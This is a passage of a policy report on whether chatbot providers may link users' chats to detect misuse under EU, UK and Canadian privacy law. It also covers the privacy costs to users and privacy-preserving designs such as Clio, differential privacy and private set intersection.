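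Under the GDPR, a chatbot provider is profiling a user if its software links her chats and scores the risk that she is misusing the service. For example, a hypothetical freelance web designer in Lyon has used a chatbot for six months to build login pages, mailing scripts and newsletters for clients. She has also asked it about her migraines, her trade union and a local election. The provider's software joins all these chats and adds a second account from the same network address, which belongs to the man at the next desk. It then gives her a score of 0.8 for the risk that she is assembling phishing kits.

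### Finding a legal basis

Consent is of little use here, since a real phisher would refuse it or withdraw it. A contract with the user covers only what the service can't do without, and the chatbot can answer the designer's questions without scoring her. Two other bases, legal obligation and public task, require a law that gives the provider the job. A fifth covers protecting someone's life. What remains is "legitimate interests", for which the provider has to pass a three-part test:

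1. It, or someone else, has a lawful interest in the processing. Preventing fraud and keeping a network secure both count, and the people whom phishers rob have an interest too.
2. The processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well.
3. The user's interests and rights do not outweigh that interest.

The leading case on combining data is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had forbidden Meta to combine people's Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites without their consent. In July 2023 the Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to do this for personalised advertising. The judges noted that processing on this scale could make users feel that someone was constantly watching their private lives. They were more open to security as a reason, but left the German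 court to check whether Meta needed the outside data for that purpose.

An AI provider has a stronger argument on necessity than Meta had. Isak and Dressman caught many more attacks by combining sessions, but that does not prove that a provider needs six months of sessions or the full text of each. The third part of the test depends largely on what users would reasonably expect and how badly a mistake could hurt them. A provider would probably pass if it links chats only within one account, looks for a short list of serious abuses and responds by refusing to help. A general suspicion score is much harder to defend if it also draws on a second account that the provider guesses belongs to the same user.

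The same judgment is a serious obstacle to anything like a suspicious activity report. The Court held that a commercial company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police prevent and prosecute crime, because this is unrelated to its business. It may collect such data if a law obliges it to. The company also cannot use the protection of life as a blanket reason for preventive processing.

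The GDPR's preamble accepts that a company may report a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case. A provider may not, however, set up monitoring in order to supply the police with information. These two positions are compatible if the monitoring is treated separately from the report. A provider may look for misuse to protect its service and its users' potential victims, and may then report a particular crime it finds.

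### What may go into the profile

Besides having a legal basis, a company must comply with **purpose limitation**, which means that it may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. If the provider told the designer at the start that it would compare her chats to detect fraud, that was one of the original purposes. If it told her only that it saved her chats so she could return to them, it has to show that scoring her is compatible with that purpose. The relevant factors include the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for her and any safeguards.

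**Data minimisation** requires the provider to use no more data than it needs. Isak and Dressman's detector records which components of an attack a user has obtained, so a provider could keep those records and leave unrelated details, such as the user's migraines, out of the profile. **Storage limitation** requires the provider to delete the records once it no longer needs them, so keeping them forever would breach this rule. Anthropic's practice of keeping some safety scores for years after deleting the chats they were based on would need a good justification in Europe, especially since the GDPR also requires data to be accurate.

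Article 9 prohibits companies from processing **special categories** of data, which include health, political opinions and trade union membership, unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims, data that people have plainly made public themselves, and a substantial public interest laid down in law. Legitimate interests is not one of them. In the Meta case, the Court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive.

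A strict reading of this rule would stop the provider from scanning the designer's chats for phishing, because they also mention her migraines. It would also cast doubt on the legality of many everyday services, so courts may look for a way to soften it. Until they do, Article 9 is probably a bigger legal risk for a provider than the balancing test. The provider can reduce that risk by filtering out sensitive passages before it links anything, although the filter itself has to process those passages first.

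**Suspected crimes** may come under Article 10, which lets a private company handle data about criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it. It is unclear whether the designer's score of 0.8 counts as such data, because nobody has charged her with anything. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that information about a prosecution counts even without a conviction, but a company's private suspicion involves no legal proceedings.

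National laws differ on what they authorise. Dutch law, for example, lets a company process data about crimes that someone has committed, or can be expected to commit, against the company or its staff. A provider could rely on this rule to process data about a user who threatens its employees, but not about one who is preparing to rob a bank's customers. The American exception for protecting a provider's own rights and property has a similar gap.

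### What the user can do about it

Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Losing a chatbot account may not be significant for someone who uses it for recipes, but it could be for the designer, who earns her living with it. The provider would be wise to have a person review her case, and that person must have the time and authority to overrule the software.

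In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, if a provider sent the designer's score of 0.8 to its competitors and they refused her service largely because of it, the provider could be responsible for an automated decision under Article 22.

The designer also has a right of access, so she can ask for her data, including the score, and for a meaningful explanation of any automated decision. If the provider claims that its method is a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against her right, as the Court of Justice decided in 2025. If the provider has mistakenly linked the second account to her, sending her a complete copy would disclose a stranger's conversations. But if it withholds them because they might belong to someone else, it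 admits that it is not sure of the link on which it based her score.

Finally, she can object to processing based on legitimate interests. She would explain that she builds login pages for a living, and the provider would have to stop the processing unless it could demonstrate compelling reasons that override her interests. A real phisher can also object, but the objection should fail if the provider has strong evidence of fraud. If the provider breaks these rules, regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

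### Why a bank has an easier time

A French bank that monitors the designer's account can rely on a legal obligation, so it does not have to pass the balancing test. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive requires national laws that make banks scrutinise transactions throughout the customer relationship and report suspicions. The directive also sets how long banks must keep the records and lets national law restrict the customer's access to them. From July 2027, the regulation that contains the Article 75 rules on data-sharing partnerships will expressly permit banks to process sensitive and criminal data where strictly necessary, subject to safeguards.

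| Question under the GDPR | Bank looking for money laundering | Chatbot provider looking for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legal obligation | Legitimate interests, after a balancing test |
| How long to keep records | In general, five years after the relationship ends | Only as long as the provider can justify |
| Data on suspected crimes | The law authorises it | Depends on national law |
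| Can the person see the suspicion? | Usually not | Usually, with exceptions |
| Can the person object? | No | Yes, unless the provider has compelling reasons |

The bank's advantage comes from legislation that both requires the monitoring and limits what the bank may do with the data, for example by barring its reuse for marketing. Someone who cites banks as a precedent for linking chats in Europe is arguing that legislators should pass a comparable law for chatbots.

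### What a new European law would have to contain

A law requiring providers to link chats would interfere with the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court of Justice strikes down or narrows laws that interfere with these rights more than is strictly necessary. Its judgment on airline passenger data is the closest guide to what it would accept.

EU law requires airlines to send booking data to national police units, which check every passenger automatically against databases and fixed criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court upheld this system but read several limits into it. A law on chats would need equivalents:

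- **Serious crimes only.** The system may serve only to fight terrorism and serious crime that has an objective link to air travel. A chatbot law would have to name its targets, such as biological weapons, and could not cover every breach of a company's terms.
- **Criteria set in advance.** The police may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention. The judges were also concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a system had flagged a passenger.
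- **Human review.** A person has to check each match before the authorities act against the passenger.
- **Short storage.** The state may keep everyone's data for six months. After that it may keep only the data of people for whom there is objective evidence of a risk.
- **Independent approval.** Before officials consult the stored records later, a court or independent body must agree, except in urgent cases.

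The ban on self-learning criteria would favour Isak and Dressman's checklists, which experts write before anyone is flagged and which come fairly close to fixed criteria, over the monitor that Brown and colleagues built. That monitor forms its clusters from incoming traffic, so whether it flags a request depends partly on what other users typed that week. A provider would have trouble explaining such a flag to the designer or to a court.

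The Court did not strike down the passenger system over its false alarms, although it noted that at least five out of six people the system flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be of no interest. At the error rates that Brown and colleagues measured, chat monitoring on a large service would flag far more people wrongly for each person it flagged correctly. Chats also reveal far more about a person than a seat number and a payment method do.

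In November 2022, the Court struck down an EU rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public to fight money laundering (C-37/20). It reasoned that anyone could copy the data and build profiles of the owners, while the main responsibility for fighting money laundering lies with the authorities and with institutions such as banks. The EU had previously limited access to people with a legitimate interest, and it argued that this term had been hard to define. The Court held that this difficulty did not justify giving the general public access.

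A watchlist of banned chatbot users that any AI company could consult would have a similar weakness. The law would need to specify who may consult the list, for what reason, and what duty they have to investigate before acting on it. The judges' reply about definitions also poses a problem for chat monitoring, since legislators might be tempted to have providers scan every chat because suspicious ones are hard to define.

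### Threats to life and the ban on general monitoring

The EU already has one reporting duty that might apply to chatbots. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the police promptly when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. OpenAI's own threshold for reporting is higher, requiring an imminent and credible risk.

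Whether a chatbot is a hosting service is open to argument. The act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT saves prompts so that users can return to them, which fits the definition fairly well. But people use ChatGPT mainly for the answers, which the model writes, and the storage is secondary. The argument for coverage is stronger for saved conversations and uploaded files than for a chat that the provider erases as soon as it ends.

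If Article 18 applies, it supplies the legal obligation that the Court required in the Meta case, but only for threats to life and safety, which would exclude a phishing kit. According to its preamble, the act provides no legal basis for profiling users to discover crimes. The provider must therefore report the threats it learns of but gains no new permission to look for them, much like American providers with child abuse material.

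Article 8 of the same act forbids governments to place hosting and other intermediary services under a general obligation to monitor what they store or actively look for illegal activity. Limiting the search to a few named projects would not by itself avoid the ban. In 2012, under an earlier version of the rule, the Court rejected an order that would have made a social network filter all its users' files for particular pieces of music. The network would have had to examine everyone's files to find them, just as a provider would have to examine everyone's chats to find a phishing kit.

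The reporting duty and the monitoring ban mostly apply to the same services. Both cover chatbots if they count as hosting services, and neither does if chatbots fall outside the act altogether. In that case, a national parliament could order monitoring without breaching Article 8, but it would still have to respect the GDPR and the Charter. The EU could also depart from Article 8 in a later regulation, though not from the Charter.

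### What Brussels may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR, the EU's cookie rules and other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next. Two weeks before that agreement, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The package has not yet changed the GDPR analysis.

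The definition of personal data is the part that matters most for linking. The Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A provider that received only a coded identifier for each of a shop's customers could then have argued more easily that it was free to link their sessions. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states prefer to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. Case law already leaves some room for the provider's argument, but the provider would have to make it case by case.

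The Commission's draft would also make it easier to link accounts. Current cookie rules generally require a company to get consent before reading identifying details from a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. The draft contained an exception for keeping a service secure, which might let a provider use device data to recognise a banned user who returns. The provider's use of the result would still have to comply with the GDPR.

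Europe seems reluctant to permit scanning of private messages, even for child abuse material. EU rules on confidential communications would normally stop messaging services from searching for it, so legislators created a temporary exemption for services that do this voluntarily. The exemption expired in April 2026. In July, the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) reported that members had voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from a new one. Member states adopted the new exemption later that month, and it excludes encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks* reports that the exemption lasts until April 8, 2028, while negotiations on a permanent law continue.

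The exemption concerns messages between people, so it probably does not cover what someone types to a chatbot. But companies needed legislation to search private messages even for child sexual abuse material, and that legislation is temporary and does not require them to search. A compulsory, permanent search of people's chats for fraud would go far beyond it.

### Where British law differs

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests" that need no balancing test, including detecting, investigating and preventing crime. In Britain, a provider looking for phishing kits therefore has to show that linking is necessary, but not that its interest outweighs the designer's. The act also treats reuse of data for fighting crime as generally compatible with the original purpose.

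A provider that uses this shortcut to skip the balancing test may not let software alone make a significant decision about the user; a human has to review it. British law otherwise permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does.

British law is clearer on suspected crimes. The Data Protection Act 2018 expressly counts alleged offences as criminal data, so the designer's score would probably qualify. The act lets a company process criminal and sensitive data to prevent or detect unlawful acts, if this is necessary for a substantial public interest and asking for consent would defeat the purpose. It also lets a company refuse a person's request for data if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime. The Digital Services Act, including its ban on general monitoring duties, does not apply in Britain. Of the legal systems in this section, Britain's is probably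 the one where linking is easiest to defend without a new law.

### Canada: reporting is easier than linking

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, rests on consent and has no general equivalent of legitimate interests. A provider would have to rely on users' agreement to its privacy policy, and its purpose would also have to be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own laws, which count as substantially similar to the federal one, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner thinks consent has been "warped beyond recognition". Harvey (2026), in *Speech to 3rd Annual Vancouver International Security Summit*, compares giving consent to sitting in a jetliner's cockpit with a thick manual and a control stick that may not be connected to anything.

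PIPEDA is much more permissive once a provider has found something. It allows disclosure without consent in several situations:

- **To the authorities, about a crime.** A company may report on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit.
- **In an emergency.** It may tell anyone who needs the information because of a threat to a person's life, health or security. It must then inform the person whom the information concerns, in writing and without delay.
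- **To another company, about fraud.** It may share what is reasonable to detect, suppress or prevent fraud, if asking for consent would undermine that aim.

The first permission covers fraud and malware as well as violence, and it applies even if the provider was looking for the evidence. The American Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, also lets a provider give the police chats about fraud, but without the user's consent, the provider must generally have found them inadvertently. The fraud permission also allows some linkage between companies, although a company could hardly use it to share all its users' chats.

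PIPEDA therefore allowed OpenAI to contact the police about the Tumbler Ridge killer in June 2025 if what its reviewers had read gave them reasonable grounds to believe a crime was coming. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary attributed the decision not to contact them to OpenAI's own threshold and mentioned no legal obstacle. If Canadians want more reports of this kind, they would need to change what companies are required to do, since the law already permits many such reports.

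Two weeks after the killings, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy urged the government to bring consumer chatbots under online safety law in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. On June 10, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, with safety requirements for chatbots and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly and require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group in Canada, told paNOW that the bill's effectiveness depends on the details.

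One of those details is whether a crisis protocol must consider earlier sessions. If so, Canada would require companies to link some of the most intimate conversations people have with chatbots, but let them decide whether to link requests about phishing and malware. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

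Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* that the government also introduced a long-awaited privacy bill in June. An earlier reform, Bill C-27, would have let companies use data without consent for some legitimate interests, but it died in January 2025. Such an exception would give providers a sounder basis for linking users' requests than a privacy policy that few people read. However, the privacy scholar Scassa argues in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that the exception in C-27 would have been awkward to apply to OpenAI.

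The findings that Scassa discusses came from a joint investigation by the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners, who reported in May 2026. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began in 2023, so the case had nothing to do with the killings. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that OpenAI's original collection of training data was "overbroad and therefore inappropriate", given its scale and the sensitive details it contained, such as health conditions and political views. A risk profile built from six months of chats would contain the same sort of details about a user whom the company could identify. Scassa also sees the four regulators' common approach starting to weaken, so a provider might get different answers in different provinces.

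British Columbia's commissioner opened a separate inquiry in June 2026, after OpenAI failed to supply information about its policies and its applications' interactions with the killer. In September he ordered the company to produce the documents, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The inquiry covers how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether that use is appropriate, given that the answers may influence behaviour. It does not directly address whether OpenAI should have recognised the second account or called the police, but the documents could reveal how the company handled both accounts.

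## What would operators and users give up, and which designs reduce the loss?

To link requests as thoroughly as a bank links transactions, a chatbot provider would have to identify its users, store their chats in a form it can read, and keep its reports about them secret. Each requirement would remove something people now rely on. Design can reduce the loss considerably when a provider links sessions within one account. It helps much less when the provider compares accounts, because software then has to process everyone's requests to find the few that belong together.

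### Verified identity or anonymous use

Checking identities would help detection more than almost anything else, as the case of the Tumbler Ridge killer's second account suggests.

People who confide in a chatbot because it doesn't know them would lose the most. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), LGBTQ+ users, some not yet out, valued chatbots as a private refuge. One feared that a chatbot might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people. Nine participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried about government access to conversations on subjects such as abortion. One imagined that certain prompts, together with an IP address, could reveal that someone in Texas was looking for information. These interviews are evidence that some users have this fear, but they don't measure how common it is.

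Other users feel safer with an account. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. In their written answers, 121 described a login as protection, often against a partner or relative who might get hold of their phone, while 110 felt protected by not being identifiable. One respondent refused a second login step because it would link the conversations "back to me personally".

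A password keeps a spouse out of a user's chats, and it doesn't reveal the user's legal name to the provider. A bank-style identity check would therefore do little for users who want privacy from people close to them, and it would take away the anonymity that other users want from the provider. Operators would also lose some customers at sign-up and would have to guard the identity documents they collect against theft.

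### Keeping chats or letting users delete them

A provider can't link requests for the parts of a phishing kit made over three months if the user can erase each request within a month. But deletion is the protection Kwesi's participants valued most. Each participant rated four of nine privacy controls on how much each would change their willingness to confide in a chatbot and how protected they would feel. The table gives odds ratios for some of the controls, with the ability to delete single conversations set at 1. A ratio of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deleting single conversations.

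| Control | Willingness to confide | Feeling of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete single conversations | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Keep a chat out of the account history | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Use the chatbot without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Add a second login step | 0.40 | 1.05 |
| Run the model on one's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

A ratio below 1 shows only that a control improves people's ratings less than deletion does, not that it puts them off. Of the participants who rated deletion of single conversations, 46% said they had already used it to remove emotional chats. The study's obvious weakness is that participants were imagining a chatbot, not using one in distress. It also left out people who never confide in chatbots, some of whom presumably avoid doing so because of privacy.

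About one participant in six believed that no control gives real protection. That belief would be correct if a law made providers keep chats after users pressed "delete".

Users already give up some convenience when they choose not to have their chats saved. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, someone who turns off Google's "Keep Activity" setting generally can't save chats and resume them later.

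Stored chats can leak, too. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* mentions several leaks that exposed personal chats along with names, addresses and identification numbers, though the company has a commercial interest in privacy. Linked profiles would make such a leak worse, because a thief would get the chats already sorted by person, with the most incriminating ones marked, instead of having to search for them. People whom the software had wrongly suspected would be the worst affected.

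### Readable prompts, encryption and on-device models

The provider's software can look for patterns only in text it can read, so it can't monitor models that run on the user's own device. De Mello Barreto notes that some companies are also working on homomorphic encryption, which would let a model answer a prompt without decrypting it. The commentary compares this with Meta, which reports child abuse material on public Facebook feeds but can't detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

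*New Study* (Christakis, 2026) proposes a "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive chats, in which technical constraints rather than the company's promises protect the user. This would be much better for someone who wants to discuss an abusive partner. A person building a phishing kit could also use it, unless the provider allowed a check inside the sealed system.

Kwesi's participants gave on-device processing the lowest willingness rating of all nine controls, although it is the strongest protection among them. Only 4% of those who rated it had used it for emotional conversations, and 33 participants were confused about what it meant. One thought it let people continue a conversation on another device. Users might therefore complain very little if providers abandoned on-device processing to make linking possible, but that wouldn't show that the loss was small.

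A program on the user's device could look for misuse and send the provider only an alert. This keeps the text private until the program sends an alert, but it puts a scanner on the user's own device. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that security researchers warned in 2021 that scanning devices for child abuse material would create serious security and privacy risks.

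### Secret reports, notice and appeal

Keeping a report secret from the suspect prevents them from destroying evidence or changing tactics. But secrecy does more harm when the report relies on linked accounts, because the user is often the only person who could tell the provider that one of the accounts isn't hers.

Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None of the companies says it tells users after reporting them to the police on its own initiative, although five say they generally notify users when a government asks for their data. None lists the facts that lead to a report, and only OpenAI says that a person decides. OpenAI declined to disclose how many users it had reported, according to Waldvogel and De Vynck's *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*.

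A company's documents can also conflict. OpenAI's safety notice limits police reports to imminent and credible threats to others, but its later privacy policy also allows the company to share data with governments to protect property. Users can't tell which document governs a report.

Cheon and colleagues recommend telling the user once the danger has passed, or later if notice would obstruct an investigation. This would keep most of the benefit of secrecy, since a warning after the investigation can't help the suspect evade it. Unlike the café owner, a wrongly reported user could then correct the record.

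### Do people ask less when they feel watched?

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes some users censor themselves, while others reveal too much because they wrongly assume that nobody else can see what they write. One participant in Kwesi's study feared that being too honest about mental health could lead to a police visit.

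The best measurements of such "chilling effects" are from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, found an immediate and statistically significant fall in visits to Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) puts the fall at nearly 30% for articles about terrorist groups and their techniques. Google searches changed less. Brennan Center's *What Americans Actually Do* reports a 5% drop in American searches for terms such as "dirty bomb". There were many reasons to expect no effect on searches at all, as Catherine Tucker, who co-wrote the study, noted in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

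Neither figure can be applied directly to chatbots. Both studies measured reactions to sudden news about a spy agency, and people may mind a company's fraud filter less. But someone who tells nobody about suicidal thoughts may lose far more than someone who decides against reading about dirty bombs. OpenAI estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, according to Kwesi and colleagues. If fear of being reported silenced 5% of them, that would be more than 50,000 people a week. Some of them might talk to a friend or a doctor instead, which could be better for them, but nobody knows how many.

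So far, people confide in chatbots even though providers scan their chats. In DuckDuckGo's survey, a third of users said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people. This is weak evidence that monitoring does no harm, because the same survey found that most people know little about what happens to their chats. Cheon and colleagues leave to future research whether people seek less help once they learn about police referrals. If people do seek less help, the open notice that fairness and privacy law require could make them more reluctant to ask for it.

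### What comparing accounts does to everyone else

Brown and colleagues' monitor has to compare everyone's conversations to find an attack spread over several accounts, and nearly all of those conversations belong to innocent people. A bank, by contrast, can add up the café owner's deposits without looking at any other customer's account.

The provider has to keep innocent users' requests so that it can compare later ones with them, and it may refuse one user because of what another typed. This is true even if a program turns the chats into numbers and no person reads them, although it is fair to say that the comparison itself is then not spying.

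Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment methods, device fingerprints or IP addresses, which doesn't require reading anyone's chats. However, people who live or work together often share these, and two people may even share an account. One participant in the study of American women shared one with her partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. A provider that treated that account as one person's would judge each partner partly by the other's requests.

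Comparing accounts can benefit innocent users by reducing how many of their conversations are wrongly flagged. To catch 85% of attacks in the heavier of Brown's two traffic tests, the standard monitor had to flag 9.01% of innocent conversations, while the cross-account monitor flagged 4.30%. A provider that wanted to catch that many attacks would therefore have to either process everybody's chats together or wrongly flag about twice as many innocent conversations.

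### What Clio can and cannot find

Anthropic's Clio offers a way to study millions of chats without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description, for example of the task, leaving out private details.
2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar ones.
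3. The program discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary, again without private details. A further check removes groups whose summaries still contain any.
5. The program arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which staff can browse.

An employee using Clio might see that many people ask for help with job applications, but not what any of them wrote. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats, and it sorted 94% into the right category. In an audit covering 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries.

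Clio can't be used to identify a culprit because its third step discards groups of one. Someone quietly working on a pathogen would form such a group. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Anthropic therefore uses a different version of Clio for safety work. It drops two of the four privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms this and says that only a few authorised employees can see those results. By linking accounts at the second level, this version uncovered a network of automated accounts that produced search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigated before banning the accounts.

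The version with full privacy protections could still help check other monitoring systems. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find groups of harmless users that Anthropic's safety software kept flagging, including people seeking résumé advice, programmers with security questions and Dungeons & Dragons players. A provider that linked sessions could look for its own mistakes in the same way.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, seeing only the summaries. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), those summaries tend to overstate harm because the instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour.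 Sound legal guidance, for example, can end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Such a label is therefore not evidence against the people whose conversations are grouped under it.

For the same trial, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the summaries and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report a more worrying result from attacking their own copy of Clio. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. They argue that the Imperial audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers such an attack on its live service possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. That may well be true, but Anthropic is estimating how much effort attackers will make and can't guarantee it.

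*Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool that does give a mathematical guarantee, known as differential privacy. The method adds random noise so that the results hardly depend on any one conversation. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S],$$

where $M$ is the tool, $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of chats that differ by one conversation, $S$ is any set of possible results, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1, and the tool has a 1% chance of reporting a group about a certain pathogen when a particular conversation is absent. When the conversation is present, the chance can be at most 2.7%. This protects an innocent patient from exposure, but it hides a lone culprit just as well. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to requests for Nano Banana, Google's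 image generator, to learn what people in general use it for. That is the sort of question such a tool can answer.

### Designs that limit the loss

The simplest restriction is to link a user's sessions only after one of them looks suspicious, much as most bank-sharing schemes require a suspicion first. If the first check flagged 1% of a million users, the software would open 10,000 histories instead of a million. But linking could then never catch an attack that the first check missed. In Isak and Dressman's test, the detector that judged sessions separately caught 44.6% of attacks. If a provider used it as the first check, linking could not raise that figure and could only help to clear people who had been wrongly flagged. A more sensitive first check would catch more attacks but open more histories. In either case, the provider would have to keep everyone's sessions in case it needed to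 link them.

Under de Mello Barreto's short list of catastrophic harms, software would still scan every user, but a provider looking only for signs of biological weapons would have no reason to record that a user builds login pages. The law could also forbid companies to hand over unflagged conversations in bulk. However, this design would ignore phishing and ordinary fraud, and there would be constant pressure to lengthen the list. Isak and Dressman already suggest adapting their method to notice users who are slipping into delusions or a personal crisis. This is meant to help those users, but it would turn a record of what they have obtained into one of their mental health.

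A provider can also store only the marks from Isak and Dressman's detector, such as "1010", and delete the text. A thief would learn much less from these marks than from three conversations. But nobody could then check whether a mark is right, which is also true of the safety scores that Anthropic keeps after deleting a chat. As a compromise, the provider could keep the few relevant passages, encrypted, until the time for an appeal has run out. It still couldn't search old chats for a kind of attack that experts discover later.

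Marks should expire, and this may improve accuracy as well as privacy. When Brown and colleagues had six people attack their monitor for two months, they found that ambiguous examples which stayed in its memory too long caused many false positives. One option is to let a mark fade, for instance by giving it the weight

$$w = 2^{-t/30}$$

after $t$ days. A web designer's login page from March would then count for about 1/256 as much in November, 240 days later. A patient attacker could wait as well, so a provider might let marks for pathogens fade more slowly than marks for phishing.

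Keyed identifiers protect users' identities from curious employees and some thieves. An ordinary hash of an email address gives little protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. A keyed identifier mixes a secret key into the calculation, so nobody can run that search without the key. The team that looks for patterns would see only the resulting codes, and a separate team would hold the key and look up a name only after a reviewer had confirmed a flag. If the provider changed the key every month and destroyed the old one, it could no longer use the codes to link sessions from different months. While the key exists, none of this protects users from the company as a whole or from a court order. It also doesn't protect users whose chats identify them, for example by including a CV.

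Cheon and colleagues consider human review essential before any report to the police. They also propose that companies send only the information needed to prevent the harm, and that a judge approve any use of a reported chat to punish someone for the chat itself. Human review catches mistakes that software makes with fiction or jokes, but it requires an employee to read private conversations. It is a good safeguard when software flags a few dozen people. With 147,000 flagged conversations it would be a poor one, because reviewers would be hurried and would read the chats of many more innocent users.

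Outsiders can judge these safeguards only if companies publish the results. The most useful figures would be how often a company links the wrong accounts, how many flags reviewers dismiss, and how many police reports turn out to concern harmless people. An auditor could create test accounts and see which ones the company wrongly links. The auditor should also decide what to test, because the dispute over Clio is largely about which attackers Anthropic asked the Imperial team to consider.

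### Comparing lists of banned users

Two companies can use a technique called private set intersection to find out which banned users they have in common without showing each other their lists. For example, if two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have each banned a user named Dana and both have her verified phone number, they could use that number to learn that both have banned her.

1. Both companies use the same public formula to turn every phone number on their lists into another number. Dana's becomes $h$.
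2. Alder raises each of its numbers to a secret power $a$ and sends the results to Birch. Birch raises its own to a secret power $b$ and sends those to Alder.
3. Each company raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power. Birch sends its results back to Alder in the original order.
4. Dana's entry from Alder's list is now $(h^a)^b$, and her entry from Birch's list is $(h^b)^a$. These are equal, so Alder sees a match.

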